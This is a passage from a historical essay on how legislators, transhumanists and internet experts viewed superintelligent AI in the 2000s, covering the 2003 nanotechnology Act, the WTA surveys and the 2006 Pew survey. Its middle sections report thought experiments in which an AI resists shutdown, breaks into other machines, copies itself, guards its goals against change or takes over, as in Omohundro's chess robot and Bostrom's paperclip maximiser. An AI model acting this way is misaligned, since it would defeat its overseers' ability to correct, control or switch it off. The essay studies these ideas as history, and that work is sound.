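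Sherman and Chris Bell, a Texas Democrat, also wanted to reserve at least 5% of the money for research on societal and ethical implications. Colvin had supported that figure at the hearing, and Kurzweil had suggested 3% to 5%, following the example of the Human Genome Project. The House bill authorised about $2.36 billion over three years, so 5% would have been roughly $118 million. The committee rejected the 5% proposal. Semiconductor Digest, in *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003), reported a spirited argument about whether Congress should fix an amount at all, and quoted Sherman's claim that nanotechnology was "every bit as explosive as nuclear technology". Its reporter evidently found the nonhuman intelligence amendment the oddest, and mentioned it in the article's opening sentence.

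The defeat is weak evidence that members dismissed the danger from AI. Most of the $118 million would presumably have gone to other subjects, such as toxic particles, and a member could agree with all of Sherman's speech and still dislike fixed percentages in budgets. The defeat did leave the new duty without any money of its own.

In its written explanation of the bill, the committee went further than the amendment. It asked for efforts to address the concerns raised by technologies that might create "entities with intelligence surpassing that of the average human today". This is a much lower bar than the one in Sherman's question, since about half of all people already meet it or come close. But the committee as a whole made this statement, in a report that Boehlert submitted, and it shows that at least some of the report's drafters had understood what Sherman was talking about. A few sentences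 later, the committee gave another reason for such research, that it would increase public support for nanotechnology.

### The final wording

The House passed its bill on 7 May by 405 votes to 19, according to *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, a summary by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The debate lasted almost three hours. It centred on nanotechnology's possible effects on society, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported in *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003). Nearly all members supported nanotechnology, so these effects were one of the few things left to argue about.

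Senators George Allen and Ron Wyden sponsored a companion bill, and staff from both chambers settled the differences between the bills before the final votes in November. The text the Senate passed already contained the phrase about artificial intelligence that exceeds human capacity. President Bush signed the law on 3 December.

The final wording was more definite than "nonhuman intelligence", which could include even a robot of low intelligence. The Act refers to AI that exceeds human capacity, which it does not define but which comes close to superintelligence. The programme's duty became vaguer, however, because the House bill required it to ensure that the concerns "will be addressed", while the final law required it only to ensure that they "are considered".

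Sherman's safety study also stayed in the law, as section 5(c). The National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academy of Sciences, had to carry it out as part of its first review of the programme, which was due in Congress by 10 June 2005. The study was now meant to assess the need for standards, guidelines or strategies for "responsible development". AI is the last of the six topics listed, after encryption and defensive technologies. This item omits the words about exceeding human capacity, so a reviewer could have satisfied it without discussing smarter-than-human AI.

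### Money and follow-up

The Act authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies from 2005 to 2008, none of it specifically for AI. It also provided for an American Nanotechnology Preparedness Center to study the societal, ethical, environmental, educational, legal and workforce implications of nanotechnology. The Act did not list AI among the centre's duties, so its staff could have studied smarter-than-human machines but were not required to.

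Each year the government had to tell Congress how much it was spending on section 2(b)(10). The section covers all the societal concerns together, so Congress could not tell from this figure whether any money had gone to the AI clause. An agency could, for example, spend its whole share on research into the toxicity of sunscreen and still report the total correctly.

In 2001 the National Science Foundation had invited researchers to include societal implications in their nanotechnology proposals. Few did, and the foundation funded none of them. The National Academy of Sciences attributed this largely to the design of the competition, in which social scientists had to compete with physicists for the same money and societal implications were one of six optional extras. The foundation then made the topic compulsory in proposals for some new research centres. Its summary, *Hearing on H.R. 766,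 The Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), also mentions Sherman's question and the range of answers. So the agency with the largest budget under the Act knew about the idea and knew that a topic without reserved money tends to attract no work.

The Congressional Research Service notes in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* that the Act's funding authorisations for agencies ended with 2008, but that many of its provisions have no end date. The U.S. Code of 2019 still listed AI among the topics for the study.

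Sherman stayed interested in the general subject. In June 2008 he chaired a House subcommittee hearing on genetics and other technologies for modifying human beings, and its title mentioned the possibility of a new kind of arms race. The hearing addressed the biological half of his worry in 2003, when he was unsure whether engineered people or engineered machines would come first.

Two other official documents from these years discuss very advanced machines, but neither focuses on losing control of them. In 2007 Congress's Joint Economic Committee published *Nanotechnology: The Future Is Coming Sooner Than You Think*, which discussed the Singularity by name and presented it, much as Kurzweil did, chiefly as a possible result of accelerating progress. In Britain, the government's science office commissioned *Robo-rights: Utopian Dream or Rise of the Machines?* for its 2006 horizon scan, an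 exercise in imagining distant developments. That paper was mainly about whether robots might one day claim legal rights and take on duties such as paying taxes.

### How much Congress recognised

One could fairly argue from this record that American legislators understood the risk in 2003. The briefing paper described Joy's warning, the committee endorsed research on entities smarter than people, and both chambers passed a clause more explicit than Sherman's original. Members do not seem to have found the wording ridiculous enough to remove.

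But the clause is much better evidence about Sherman than about Congress. He asked the only question about when machines would surpass people, and the law's references to AI come from two amendments he proposed. His colleagues accepted his amendments when they cost nothing and rejected the one that would have reserved money. The 405 members who voted for the House bill were voting for a popular research programme with laboratories in many districts. Joe Barton of Texas told the April hearing that he had no questions and had just come by to show support, then praised a nanotechnology centre at the University of Texas at Arlington. Even if he voted for the bill, we couldn't infer his opinion of superintelligence from that.

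The views of most members of Congress are therefore as hard to determine as those of the engineer Ruth. Some had probably never noticed the clause. Others may have thought it silly but harmless, or sensible but not worth a fight over the budget. The voice vote doesn't show which members held which view. Sherman was clearly aware of the issue and didn't dismiss it, and he did about as much as a junior member of a committee could. But even he asked the government to study the matter along with encryption and sunscreen, and did not propose any limit on what researchers could build.

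## Transhumanists and the Singularity Institute

Transhumanists often talked about superintelligence in the mid-2000s, so those who weren't worried about it had almost certainly heard of it. Some expected it to make people healthy, brilliant and nearly immortal, while others thought it would kill everyone unless somebody first solved a hard design problem. Bostrom (2005) wrote in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that transhumanists held "diverging views about the singularity", and that some thought progress in AI would probably never bring sudden, dramatic change.

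In the 1990s many people discovered transhumanism through the email list of the Extropy Institute, a Californian group whose members distrusted governments and hoped to live indefinitely. Bostrom thought that the postings varied greatly in quality but that the best were far ahead of anything in print. In 1998 he and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA), partly to free transhumanism from the "cultishness" that critics saw in it. The Singularity Institute focused mainly on AI, but the two groups had people in common. Yudkowsky (2002), in *WTA anti-Transhumanist Views?*, described himself as one of the ten members of the WTA's executive committee.

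### Kurzweil's case for optimism

Kurzweil gave the fullest version of the optimistic view in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The computing power that a dollar buys had been doubling every year or two for decades, and thirty doublings multiply it about a billion times. He argued that anyone who expected progress to continue at its recent pace would therefore be badly surprised. Joy had left open the question of where the program for an intelligent machine would come from. Kurzweil thought that brain scans were improving in the same way as computers and would eventually show engineers how the brain works, so that they could copy its methods. He expected a machine to pass as human in conversation by 2029. He dated the Singularity to 2045, when he expected people to create machine intelligence a billion times as powerful as all the human intelligence of 2005.

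As he had told Congress, he did not think of these machines as a separate species. He expected tiny robots in the bloodstream to connect people's brains to computers, and more and more of each person's thinking to happen outside the original brain. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, Hughes (2012) summarizes the prediction: human and machine consciousness would merge by 2050, and people would have very long lives and solutions to hunger and climate change.

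Kurzweil acknowledged more of the dangers than his reputation suggests. He wanted governments to spend much more on defences against engineered viruses, and he thought people would need a nanotechnological immune system to stop gray goo. But he wrote that no purely technical strategy would work against hostile AI, because a greater intelligence will always find a way around the precautions of a lesser one. His best plan, which he admitted was vague, was to encourage liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in society now, so that the machines would inherit these values.

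Kurzweil agreed with Vinge that people could not keep a superintelligence locked up, but he was calm about this mainly because he expected humans to become the superintelligence. That reason for calm would no longer apply if a company built one that was not connected to anybody's brain. It is easy to imagine that happening first, because a freestanding program doesn't require robots small enough to travel through capillaries, or people willing to have them in their bodies.

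### Why harm needs no malice

Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) and *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that superintelligent AI was a reason for worry. A machine that outdid people at science, planning and persuasion, he reasoned, could develop new technologies much faster than they could and use them to get its way. What it did with this power would depend on its goals. Evolution gave people their desires for status, comfort and company, but a machine would have whatever goals its designers had built into it, perhaps by mistake. Greater intelligence would make it better at achieving those goals but wouldn't necessarily make the goals any kinder.

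In the 2002 paper, Bostrom imagines people telling a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. In an example from the 2003 paper that later became famous, a superintelligence whose top goal is making paperclips converts first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Neither machine is hostile to people, but people live on and are made of material that it can use.

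A machine clever enough to do this would probably know that nobody wanted it, but it could know what people want without caring. People also couldn't rely on it to change its goal. A machine that wants to make paperclips can work out that it would make fewer of them if it had a different goal, so a great deal depends on getting the first goals right. Bostrom thought this tendency to keep a goal could also work in people's favour, because a machine that started out friendly would want to remain friendly.

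The argument shows that such a disaster is possible, not that it is likely. It assumes that the machine pursues one goal without limit, which no program in 2003 did in a worrying way, and that its builders fail to notice the mistake in time. In 2002 Bostrom ranked the ways humanity might come to a sudden end, roughly by probability, and put a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody shuts down. He thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of existential disaster below 25%, but he gave no separate odds for AI.

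### Yudkowsky changes his mind

As a teenager in the 1990s, Yudkowsky wanted the Singularity to come as soon as possible and wrote a good deal about how to hasten it. He reasoned that a mind much smarter than ours would be better than we are at everything, including working out what is right, so nobody would need to teach it morality. He helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build such a mind. In 2008 blog posts, he described how he had come to reject this reasoning. He first looked into safeguards only as a precaution, in case he was wrong about morality, but the more he worked on them, the less he believed that a machine would turn out well by default.

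The first product of this work was *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a book-length technical document. Much of it argues against fears of a robot revolt. Yudkowsky argued that people resent taking orders because resentment helped their ancestors survive and have children. A machine has no such ancestors, so it would not resent its makers unless somebody had built it to. This argument also removes the usual reason for expecting machines to be kind.

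Yudkowsky proposed making the machine uncertain about its own goals. It would treat the goals in its program as an imperfect copy of what the programmers had meant, and treat anything they told it as evidence about the original. If you copy down the address of a party and the host rings to say that one digit is wrong, you change it because you want to get to the party. A machine designed this way would accept correction for the same reason. The hard part is making sure that it has the goal of doing what the programmers meant. Yudkowsky later came to regard much of the document as mistaken.

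Yudkowsky was much gloomier in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he circulated in 2006 and published in 2008 in a book on global catastrophic risks. He thought the greatest danger was that people would decide too early that they understood AI. He told a story about army researchers who trained a neural network to pick out photographs of camouflaged tanks. It did very well in the laboratory but no better than chance afterwards. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. The story may well be a legend, but a program can give all the right answers in training without having learned what its makers intended, and if that program is a superintelligence, they may not get a chance to correct it.

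Yudkowsky also explained in the chapter why he expected little warning. In the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942, each splitting atom released neutrons that might split other atoms. The reaction died away while each split caused, on average, slightly less than one more, but it kept growing once the average rose slightly above one. Yudkowsky thought an AI that rewrote its own program might behave similarly. For years, each improvement might lead to only a little further improvement, until each led to more than one of the same size. Fermi had calculated the reactor's threshold in advance, but nobody knew how to do that for AI. Yudkowsky summarized the danger by writing that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

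### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal could make an AI dangerous, not just foolishly chosen ones like those in Bostrom's examples. He asked his readers to consider a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. If somebody switches it off, it will play no more chess, so it has a reason to resist. With more computers it could search more moves, so it has a reason to break into other people's machines. Copies of itself would protect its chess against accidents, and money would buy all of these things. It would also try to stop anyone from changing its goal to draughts, because that would be bad for its chess.

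Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they would be present in any sufficiently advanced machine with goals unless its designers deliberately counteracted them. He didn't mean that the machine would have instincts or feelings, or that it was bound to run amok. His is the most general form of the argument that machines could do harm without malice, because very different goals lead to the same troublesome behaviour. Designers therefore can't avoid the problem just by choosing a goal that sounds innocent.

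Omohundro was writing about machines that could take into account that they ran on a computer with an off switch. The obvious objection in 2008, that chess programs already played better than the world champion and none had tried to commit a crime, did not apply because those programs considered only moves on the board. It is harder to say how strong the drives would be. Depending on how people had built it, a robot might have some reason to resist being switched off and a much stronger reason not to upset its owner. Designers can use Omohundro's reasoning to decide what to look for, but not to predict how often they will find it.

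### Hanson's objections to a sudden takeoff

The most probing criticism of Yudkowsky came from inside the movement. Robin Hanson was an economist at George Mason University whom Bostrom considered one of the more thoughtful regulars on the Extropy Institute's email list. In November and December 2008, he and Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion on Overcoming Bias, a blog to which both contributed. They agreed that people would eventually build machines as capable as themselves and that this would transform the world, but disagreed about whether a single machine could go from unremarkable to unstoppable within weeks or even hours while everyone else made little progress.

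Hanson preferred to reason from past events. By his reckoning, economic growth had sped up enormously a few times, including when farming and industry began. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years. If intelligent machines brought another similar jump, it might double within months or weeks. But in the earlier cases, no single farm or factory took over the world. Rivals learned of good ideas and copied them, and the leaders found it more profitable to trade than to do everything themselves. Hanson expected AI to spread through the economy in the same way.

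Hanson also disagreed with Yudkowsky about what intelligence requires. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights might be enough to set off an intelligence explosion, but Hanson thought that a capable mind needs an enormous number of small pieces of knowledge. If so, no team could develop everything by itself, and a machine that tried to improve itself without help would soon fall behind machines that used everyone's improvements. Hanson thought the first human-level machines were more likely to be detailed copies of human brains, which would start with human knowledge and, to some extent, human values.

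Yudkowsky replied that history was a poor guide because human brains had stayed much the same throughout it. Farmers invented better ploughs, but the ploughs did not make them better at inventing. A machine that improved its own intelligence would be improving its ability to make further improvements. He also pointed out that human and chimpanzee brains are built on similar lines and that their differences evolved over a few million years, yet only humans have been to the moon, and chimpanzees have not gained a share of the benefits by trading with us.

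Hanson complained that this reasoning depended on abstractions that Yudkowsky had devised and nobody had tested against past cases. Both men had a point, since a trend can tell us little about what happens when its main cause changes. No experiment in 2008 could have decided between them. Many others also doubted a sudden explosion, including most of the AI researchers on a panel that met in 2008 and 2009.

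The disagreement matters for what people should do. On Yudkowsky's view, one project would decide everything, and it had to get the machine's goals right the first time. If Hanson was right, there would be many machines with many owners, people would see some of them go wrong and correct them, and laws and property rights would matter at least as much as the design of any one machine. Hanson saw dangers in this future too. He thought machines could push wages down to the cost of making more machines, so people would need to own some capital to live on. But he thought the disaster Yudkowsky wanted to prepare for was unlikely.

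### What the association told its members

The WTA's *Transhumanist FAQ*, which Bostrom (2003) wrote with comments from dozens of others, was meant to express something near a consensus. It says that the AI systems of the time did not threaten human existence, but that a superintelligence "with goals amounting to indifference or hostility to human welfare" could cause human extinction. It also mentions the danger that the first superintelligence would serve only its programmers or the company that paid for it, leaving nearly everyone else with no say in the future. In the FAQ, Bostrom put the total chance of existential disaster at no less than 20%, slightly lower than in his paper of the year before.

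One of the questions is whether posthumans or superintelligent machines will threaten people who have not enhanced themselves. Posthumans are people, or their successors, with abilities far beyond the present human range. Most of the answer is about enhanced people, and it is reassuring. Bostrom points out that the tallest 90% of the population could already band together to enslave the shortest 10%, but don't. He discusses machines only in the last paragraph, where he says they might raise concern "perhaps in a few decades". He says the builders of a superintelligence should give it friendliness to humans as its top goal, and that before running it they should have to make a strong case that this would be safer than the alternatives. He doesn't say who would hear the case or who would stop them if it was weak.

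The FAQ also gives members several reasons to hurry. Bostrom rejected Joy's relinquishment in favour of "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. He put superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, because it could help people to handle nanotechnology safely, while nanotechnology could not help them to handle superintelligence. Another reason was that about 150,000 people die every day, so if new technology could end ageing, each week's delay would mean about a million avoidable deaths.

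His advice on timing was less clear. In one place he urged people in many professions to think deeply about superintelligence before anyone built it, and called this perhaps the most important task our species would ever face. In another he wrote that AI would pose a serious risk only when it approached human abilities, and that "at that point" people should promote friendly AI. A reader who remembered only the second passage could accept the whole argument about extinction and still put the problem off for twenty years. That passage is the closest thing in transhumanist literature to an official excuse for inaction, although he was doing more than almost anyone to get people to act.

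On 1 March 2005, the WTA's board unanimously adopted a statement on AI in response to a debate about "robot ethics". The board supported more capable AI and asked that any system powerful enough to pose a risk have "adequate safeguards". It did not specify the safeguards or mention extinction. Most of the statement is about how people should treat machines. It says that sentient machines would deserve moral consideration, that their creators would be responsible for their welfare, and that lawyers should consider whether they might own property or vote. The religious magazine First Things reprinted the statement to attack it. The magazine's writer objected that transhumanists were ready to give rights to "man-made contraptions" while denying that some severely disabled people were persons. He did not complain about the risk from AI.

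The board said that advanced AI could be the most important event in history and that people should approach it carefully. The main transhumanist organisation had therefore officially recognised the danger by 2005, though it devoted one sentence to the danger and several to the rights of machines.

### What members thought

Official documents reflect the views of the people who write them, and Bostrom was unusually worried. The WTA also surveyed its members, and more than 1,100 people answered two early surveys, according to *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* (Hughes, 2007). In that paper James Hughes, a sociologist and the association's executive director from 2004 to 2006, dates the surveys to 2004 and 2005, but in an earlier email to the Extropy list, *Politics of the WTA* (Hughes, 2006), he put the first in 2003. The association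 had about 3,000 members, so the response was large even if some people answered twice.

Hughes used the results to find the ten statements on which members agreed most, so that people could test whether they were transhumanists. None of the ten was about danger from AI. Of those who answered, 92% thought it would be good if people could become many times more intelligent, 81% cared about the well-being of all sentient beings, including "artificial intellects", and 78% would consider moving their minds into computers if that were the only way to go on living.

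This doesn't prove that members were relaxed. Hughes was looking for statements that nearly everyone accepted, so a statement about AI risk might have missed the list because members disagreed about it. The most informative result is that 94% thought people had a better chance of turning new technology to their advantage by embracing it than by trying to ban it, which was an almost unanimous rejection of Joy's remedy. Members ranged from communists to anarcho-capitalists, so they were not just repeating a party line about free markets. But some may have rejected a ban and still been frightened, as Yudkowsky was.

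The WTA released a third survey, from 2007, in January 2008. Almost a third of respondents agreed that new technologies "will cause an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". Reynolds (2008), in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, italicized "cataclysmic" and concluded that a large minority seemed happy to promote technologies that they expected to have terrible results. He also noted that only 46% thought humans and posthumans could coexist in one society, and inferred that most members foresaw serious conflict. He did not report how many people had answered.

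Reynolds read too much into both results. The statement about 2040 mentions neither AI nor harm. "Cataclysmic" usually suggests a disaster, but it can also mean a great upheaval, and a member who eagerly awaited Kurzweil's Singularity might have agreed with the statement as readily as one who expected to die in it. A later survey, reported in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* (Hughes 2013), supports this reading. It included an almost identical statement with the date moved to 2050, and this was the statement most closely tied to support for "singularitarianism", the outlook of people who look to a coming Singularity. Among supporters, 52% agreed with it, compared with 31% of everyone else. If respondents had understood it as a prediction of catastrophe, it would be surprising for supporters to agree so much more often. Hughes warned, though, that some supporters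 were afraid of every Singularity except the one they preferred.

On the question of coexistence, the other 54% may have included people who had no opinion, people who thought everyone would become posthuman, and people who expected the two groups to live apart, as well as any who expected a fight. The FAQ had suggested that an ideal society might let people form separate communities if they wished.

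The third survey does show that most members did not expect an upheaval of this kind by 2040. Hughes, citing a report that the association published in 2008, writes that only a minority of transhumanists expected the Singularity by 2050. This fits with another survey from 2007, in which the futurist Bruce Klein asked 888 people when AI would surpass human-level intelligence. About half gave a date before 2050, according to AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey*. Klein described his respondents only as "friends", so the result can't be generalized to any larger group, but they presumably included many people who liked thinking about the future, and even they were split over whether it would happen in the next four decades.

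According to Hughes, few of the keenest believers were as anxious as the computer scientist Hugo de Garis, who expected runaway machines to bring an apocalypse, or as optimistic as Kurzweil about what would happen to ordinary people. He says most thought the future might be hard on those left behind but expected to be among the lucky ones who merged with the machines. Hughes belonged to a rival, left-wing branch of the movement that found all this irritatingly religious, and he may have been a little unfair. If he was right, many of the people who took superintelligence most seriously were worried mainly for other people.

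### How small the movement was

The WTA had about 3,000 members in more than a hundred countries in 2005, and about 3,800 by the end of 2006. Volunteers did all the work until it hired its first employee around the middle of the decade. Its first fundraising drive ended in January 2008. According to Fight Aging!'s *World Transhumanist Association Pledge Drive*, two donors had promised to match gifts of up to $25,000, and the organisers hoped 250 members would give $100 each. AI was only one of the association's interests, and probably not the main one for members who had joined in the hope of living longer.

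The Singularity Institute was the only organisation at the time whose main purpose was to make superintelligence safe. In the mid-2000s it had a handful of staff, and Yudkowsky did most of the research. Its funding came from donations of well under a million dollars a year. In 2006 the investor Peter Thiel offered to match up to $100,000 in gifts, a large sum for the institute.

The institute was better at drawing crowds. In May 2006 it helped to organise the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford, which drew more than a thousand people, a bigger audience than Joy and Kurzweil had attracted there six years earlier. The speakers included Kurzweil, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, as well as critics such as Douglas Hofstadter and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. Kurzweil was the best-known speaker and his book had come out a few months before, so many in the audience had probably come to hear his optimistic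 predictions. Probably fewer than ten people in the world earned a living by trying to prevent a disaster caused by superintelligent AI.

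## The Pew survey of internet experts, 2006

The people who built and studied the internet were a larger group than the transhumanists, who had joined their groups because they already liked thinking about the far future. Most of the internet experts had no special interest in superintelligence. In the winter of 2005–06, the Pew Internet & American Life Project, part of the Pew Research Center in Washington, and Elon University in North Carolina asked several hundred of these experts whether they agreed with seven scenarios for the year 2020. In one scenario, technology got beyond human control and created dangers that people noticed too late, and 42% agreed with it. Their written comments suggest that most of them were not thinking of superintelligent AI, so the figure probably doesn't show that worry about it had spread widely by 2006.

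### Who answered

The survey grew out of a project in which researchers searched documents from 1990 to 1995 for predictions about the internet and identified about 200 longtime experts. They invited these experts to take an earlier survey and to bring in others, and 304 people took part. For *The Future of the Internet II*, Anderson and Rainie (2006) invited the same 304 people to take the new one and to pass the invitation on to respected colleagues. They also approached active members of organisations such as the Internet Society and the World Wide Web Consortium, and some people came from Pew's own email list. Between 30 November 2005 and 4 April 2006, 742 people answered.

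Statisticians call this a snowball sample. Its weakness is that people forward invitations to people they know, who may well think as they do. Nobody knows how many people saw the invitation and ignored it, or whether those who replied worried more about technology than those who didn't. Anderson and Rainie gave no margin of error and warned that the results described only the people who had answered.

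More than half of the respondents had been online before 1993, and about a quarter lived outside North America. The web edition of Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet II* reports that 19% chose research scientist as their main area of internet interest, 12% entrepreneur or business leader, 11% technology developer or administrator, and 10% author, editor or journalist. Another 9% were futurists or consultants, and 2% were legislators or politicians. AI research was not one of the categories. The respondents knew a great deal about networks, but many probably knew no more about AI than other well-read people.

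### Four claims in one question

The scenario, headed "Autonomous technology is a problem", was that by 2020 "intelligent agents and distributed control" would cut people out of some key activities, such as surveillance, security and tracking. At the time, an intelligent agent meant a program that carried out tasks for its user, such as sorting email or comparing prices. Technology beyond human control would then create "dangers and dependencies" that nobody would recognise until it was impossible to reverse them. Change would keep accelerating along a "J-curve", a line that starts nearly flat and then shoots upwards.

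This question combines at least four claims: automated systems would take over surveillance and similar work, people would come to depend on them, the harm would be irreversible, and change would keep speeding up. A respondent could believe some of these and doubt others, but could only agree or disagree with the whole. One anonymous respondent wrote, "Too many different thoughts here… agree with some of them." The designers combined the claims on purpose to provoke long written answers.

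There is no superintelligence in the scenario, or even a machine as clever as a person. Ruth, the software engineer, might have agreed with it because she had read about innocent travellers who couldn't get their names off an airline watch list. Someone who shared Yudkowsky's fears and expected a superintelligence to kill everyone in 2035 would have had to disagree, because the scenario was about 2020.

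About 310 people (42%) agreed, 400 (54%) disagreed and 4% did not respond. The 42% looks less striking beside the survey's other six scenarios. Agreement ranged from 42% to 58% across all seven, and this scenario tied for lowest with one in which English displaced some other languages. More people (58%) agreed that "technology refuseniks" would form a separate culture and that some of them would commit acts of terror or violence. A result near the middle is not very surprising when a question contains several ideas and most people accept some of them.

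### How 42% became a "majority"

Pew's press release of 24 September 2006 reported that most respondents expected humans to remain in charge of technology, but that "a significant 42%" were pessimistic. The next sentence called these pessimists "this significant majority", presumably a slip for "minority". The release also called the result one of the major surprises in the survey, which made it more tempting to repeat.

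Bloggers pasted the sentence into their posts. Stephen's Lighthouse printed it above the correct figures, and the blogger apparently didn't notice that they disagreed. Memex's *The Net in 2020* listed it among the main conclusions. Burningbird's *Fear no tech* copied it too, but called the survey "flawed, almost beyond belief" for its packaged scenarios and hand-picked respondents. The media critic Geert Lovink, who had taken part in the survey, forwarded the whole release to a mailing list (Lovink, 2006, *Pew*) and complained that Pew had consulted a narrow "expertocracy" whose answers were predictable.

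*Internet Visionaries* (2006), an article on the trade news site Internet News, gave the number correctly but got one respondent's view wrong. In it, Lee Rainie, the director of the Pew project, called the result "a very split verdict" and said that some of the most pessimistic respondents were among the most accomplished technologists. The article's example was Anthony Rutkowski of the internet company VeriSign. But Rutkowski had written that calling autonomous technology a problem was "fairly clueless", so he was one of the least pessimistic people in the survey.

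Elon University's own news release, *The Future of the Internet II*, names the rise of machines "that operate beyond human control" as one of the themes of the predictions, and only several pages later reports that 54% disagreed with the survey's scenario. It then overstates their confidence by saying they thought the technology would stay under control and "does not raise concern". They had rejected one dramatic scenario set for a specific date, and some of them were still worried.

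### The engineers and the power plug

The written answers are more informative than the percentages, and Elon University's *The 2006 Survey* describes them as the most valuable result. Respondents could sign their comments or leave them anonymous. The organisers published only a selection of each kind, so counting them wouldn't show how common each view was, but they do show how respondents understood the question.

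Engineers and computer scientists were prominent among those who disagreed, and many objected to the phrase "impossible to reverse". David Clark of MIT, one of the internet's pioneers, expected automated agents to be everywhere and to be both helpful and a nuisance, but wrote that "we will not lose control of our ability to regulate them". Fred Baker, who chaired the board of the Internet Society, argued that no computer would be completely out of control as long as people could unplug it. Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon pointed out that machines had replaced telephone operators without any such loss of control.

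Baker's point holds for most software. A faulty program doesn't know that it has a plug, so somebody can switch it off and repair it. But the scenario was also about dependence, and people may be unable to switch off a system that runs the banks or the electricity supply without doing serious harm. Pekka Nikander, of the telecommunications company Ericsson, came close to admitting this. He thought that no technical change was irreversible while humans controlled the police and armed forces, but added that the reversal might take the form of "a socioeconomic collapse". That is not reassuring, and it resembles Kaczynski's claim that people would one day depend on machines too much to turn them off. Pulling the plug would be even less effective against a superintelligence, for the reason Omohundro gave two years later with his chess robot. Baker had no reason to discuss that case, because the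 survey question didn't raise it.

Other respondents were calm because they expected someone else to watch for the danger. Kerry Kelley of the internet company Snapnames.com wrote that Pew's asking the question suggested that the scenario would not happen, since the people who set technical standards had enough "healthy paranoia". An anonymous respondent expected "plenty of watchdogs", and another hoped that journalists would prevent it. Relying on others was reasonable for surveillance, which already had professional watchdogs, some of whom answered the survey. It would have been a poor reason to be calm about superintelligence, because almost nobody had the job of watching for it.

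### "The AI bogeyman"

Some respondents dismissed the scenario as fiction. Hal Varian, an economist at Berkeley and Google, called it "a great science fiction plot" and said he was sceptical about intelligent agents taking over "anytime soon". Seth Finkelstein, a programmer and anti-censorship campaigner, called it "the AI bogeyman", which was "always around 20 years away, whatever the year". The anonymous answers collected by Elon University include "Pure fantasy", "Paranoia, pure and simple" and a comparison with the Y2K bug, a computer fault that caused much less trouble in 2000 than many people had feared. About half a dozen mention *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, mostly to say that nothing like that would happen.

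The respondents had heard of machines taking over. They brought up the films and the bogeyman themselves when asked about surveillance and tracking systems, so the idea must have been near the front of their minds. They were unconcerned because they dismissed it, at least as something that could happen by 2020.

Finkelstein's joke also contains a serious argument, since earlier forecasts such as Good's had failed. But the argument is only about when superintelligent AI might arrive, and only a few of the sceptics treated its danger as a separate question. Simon Woodside, who ran a Canadian software company, thought autonomous systems would become a serious problem only when they were sophisticated enough to be conscious, and put "true AI" 50 to 100 years away. He seems to have accepted that there might be a danger, but left it for later generations to deal with.

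Pew Research Center reported that the people who wrote code and ran the network were the most dismissive of the scenario, while many sociologists, government workers and policy makers thought parts of it deserved serious discussion. Like the robot-builders who voted in 2000, programmers knew the difficulties firsthand but had some reason to defend their trade. Elle Tracy, a consultant who had worked in the industry, thought the problem was pride. She wrote that she agreed with the scenario only because she had seen programmers there treat testing as less important than clever code.

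### What frightened people who agreed

Many respondents saw surveillance as the danger. Marc Rotenberg, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, called the scenario "the single greatest challenge facing us in the early years of the 21st century". He warned that people were building "architectures of surveillance over which we will lose control", and recommended thinking about *Frankenstein* and Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, fictional rules that stop robots from harming people. Rotenberg was worried about what governments and companies would do with personal data, although his references to robots, read alone, could easily be mistaken for a warning about AI.

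The survey's timing probably added to respondents' worries about how people would use technology. In December 2005, a few weeks after the survey opened, the New York Times revealed that the National Security Agency had been eavesdropping on Americans without warrants. Several anonymous respondents mentioned the scandal, and one wrote, "I am not as worried about machines as I am people using machines." Respondents on both sides of the vote feared that the powerful would misuse technology. Some disagreed with the scenario because they thought governments and large corporations would remain firmly in control.

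A second group was afraid of complicated systems that nobody fully understood. The writer Howard Rheingold pointed to power grids, which already sometimes failed in ways their operators could not predict. Henry Potts of University College London noted that trading software had already moved stock markets in ways nobody wanted, though he had no fear of robots "looking like Arnold Schwarzenegger". Gwynne Kostin, of the US Department of Homeland Security, recalled that during Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when there was no electricity and the equipment was under water, somebody had proposed a data standard for emergency deployments. An anonymous respondent who had worked for the federal government said the tax authorities had recorded a sister's birthday as 31 June instead of 3 June, and she had just spent a long time trying to get it changed.

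That sister had really lost control of a machine, and so had the air passengers in an example from Leigh Estabrook, a professor at the University of Illinois. Estabrook wrote that human beings always have control but often give it up, as when an airline agent says that "the computer won't allow it". She added that she could also have said she agreed with the scenario, so the same beliefs could have led her to either answer.

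Many of the anonymous respondents wrote that the scenario had already come true, with comments such as "This is already happening" and "We are already on that path". These comments are the best evidence of what respondents who agreed with the scenario meant. Nobody in 2006 could have thought that superintelligent machines had already escaped human control, so these respondents must have been thinking of watch lists, identity theft and automated telephone menus.

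### Saffo's pets

Paul Saffo, who directed the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California, did write about superintelligence. He found the question overdramatic but thought the trend was right. He called the fear that our creations would enslave us an old literary cliché. He feared what he considered a worse and much more likely outcome, in which machines would become intelligent some time after 2020, evolve rapidly and "end up treating us as pets", though he took comfort that they were very unlikely to eat us.

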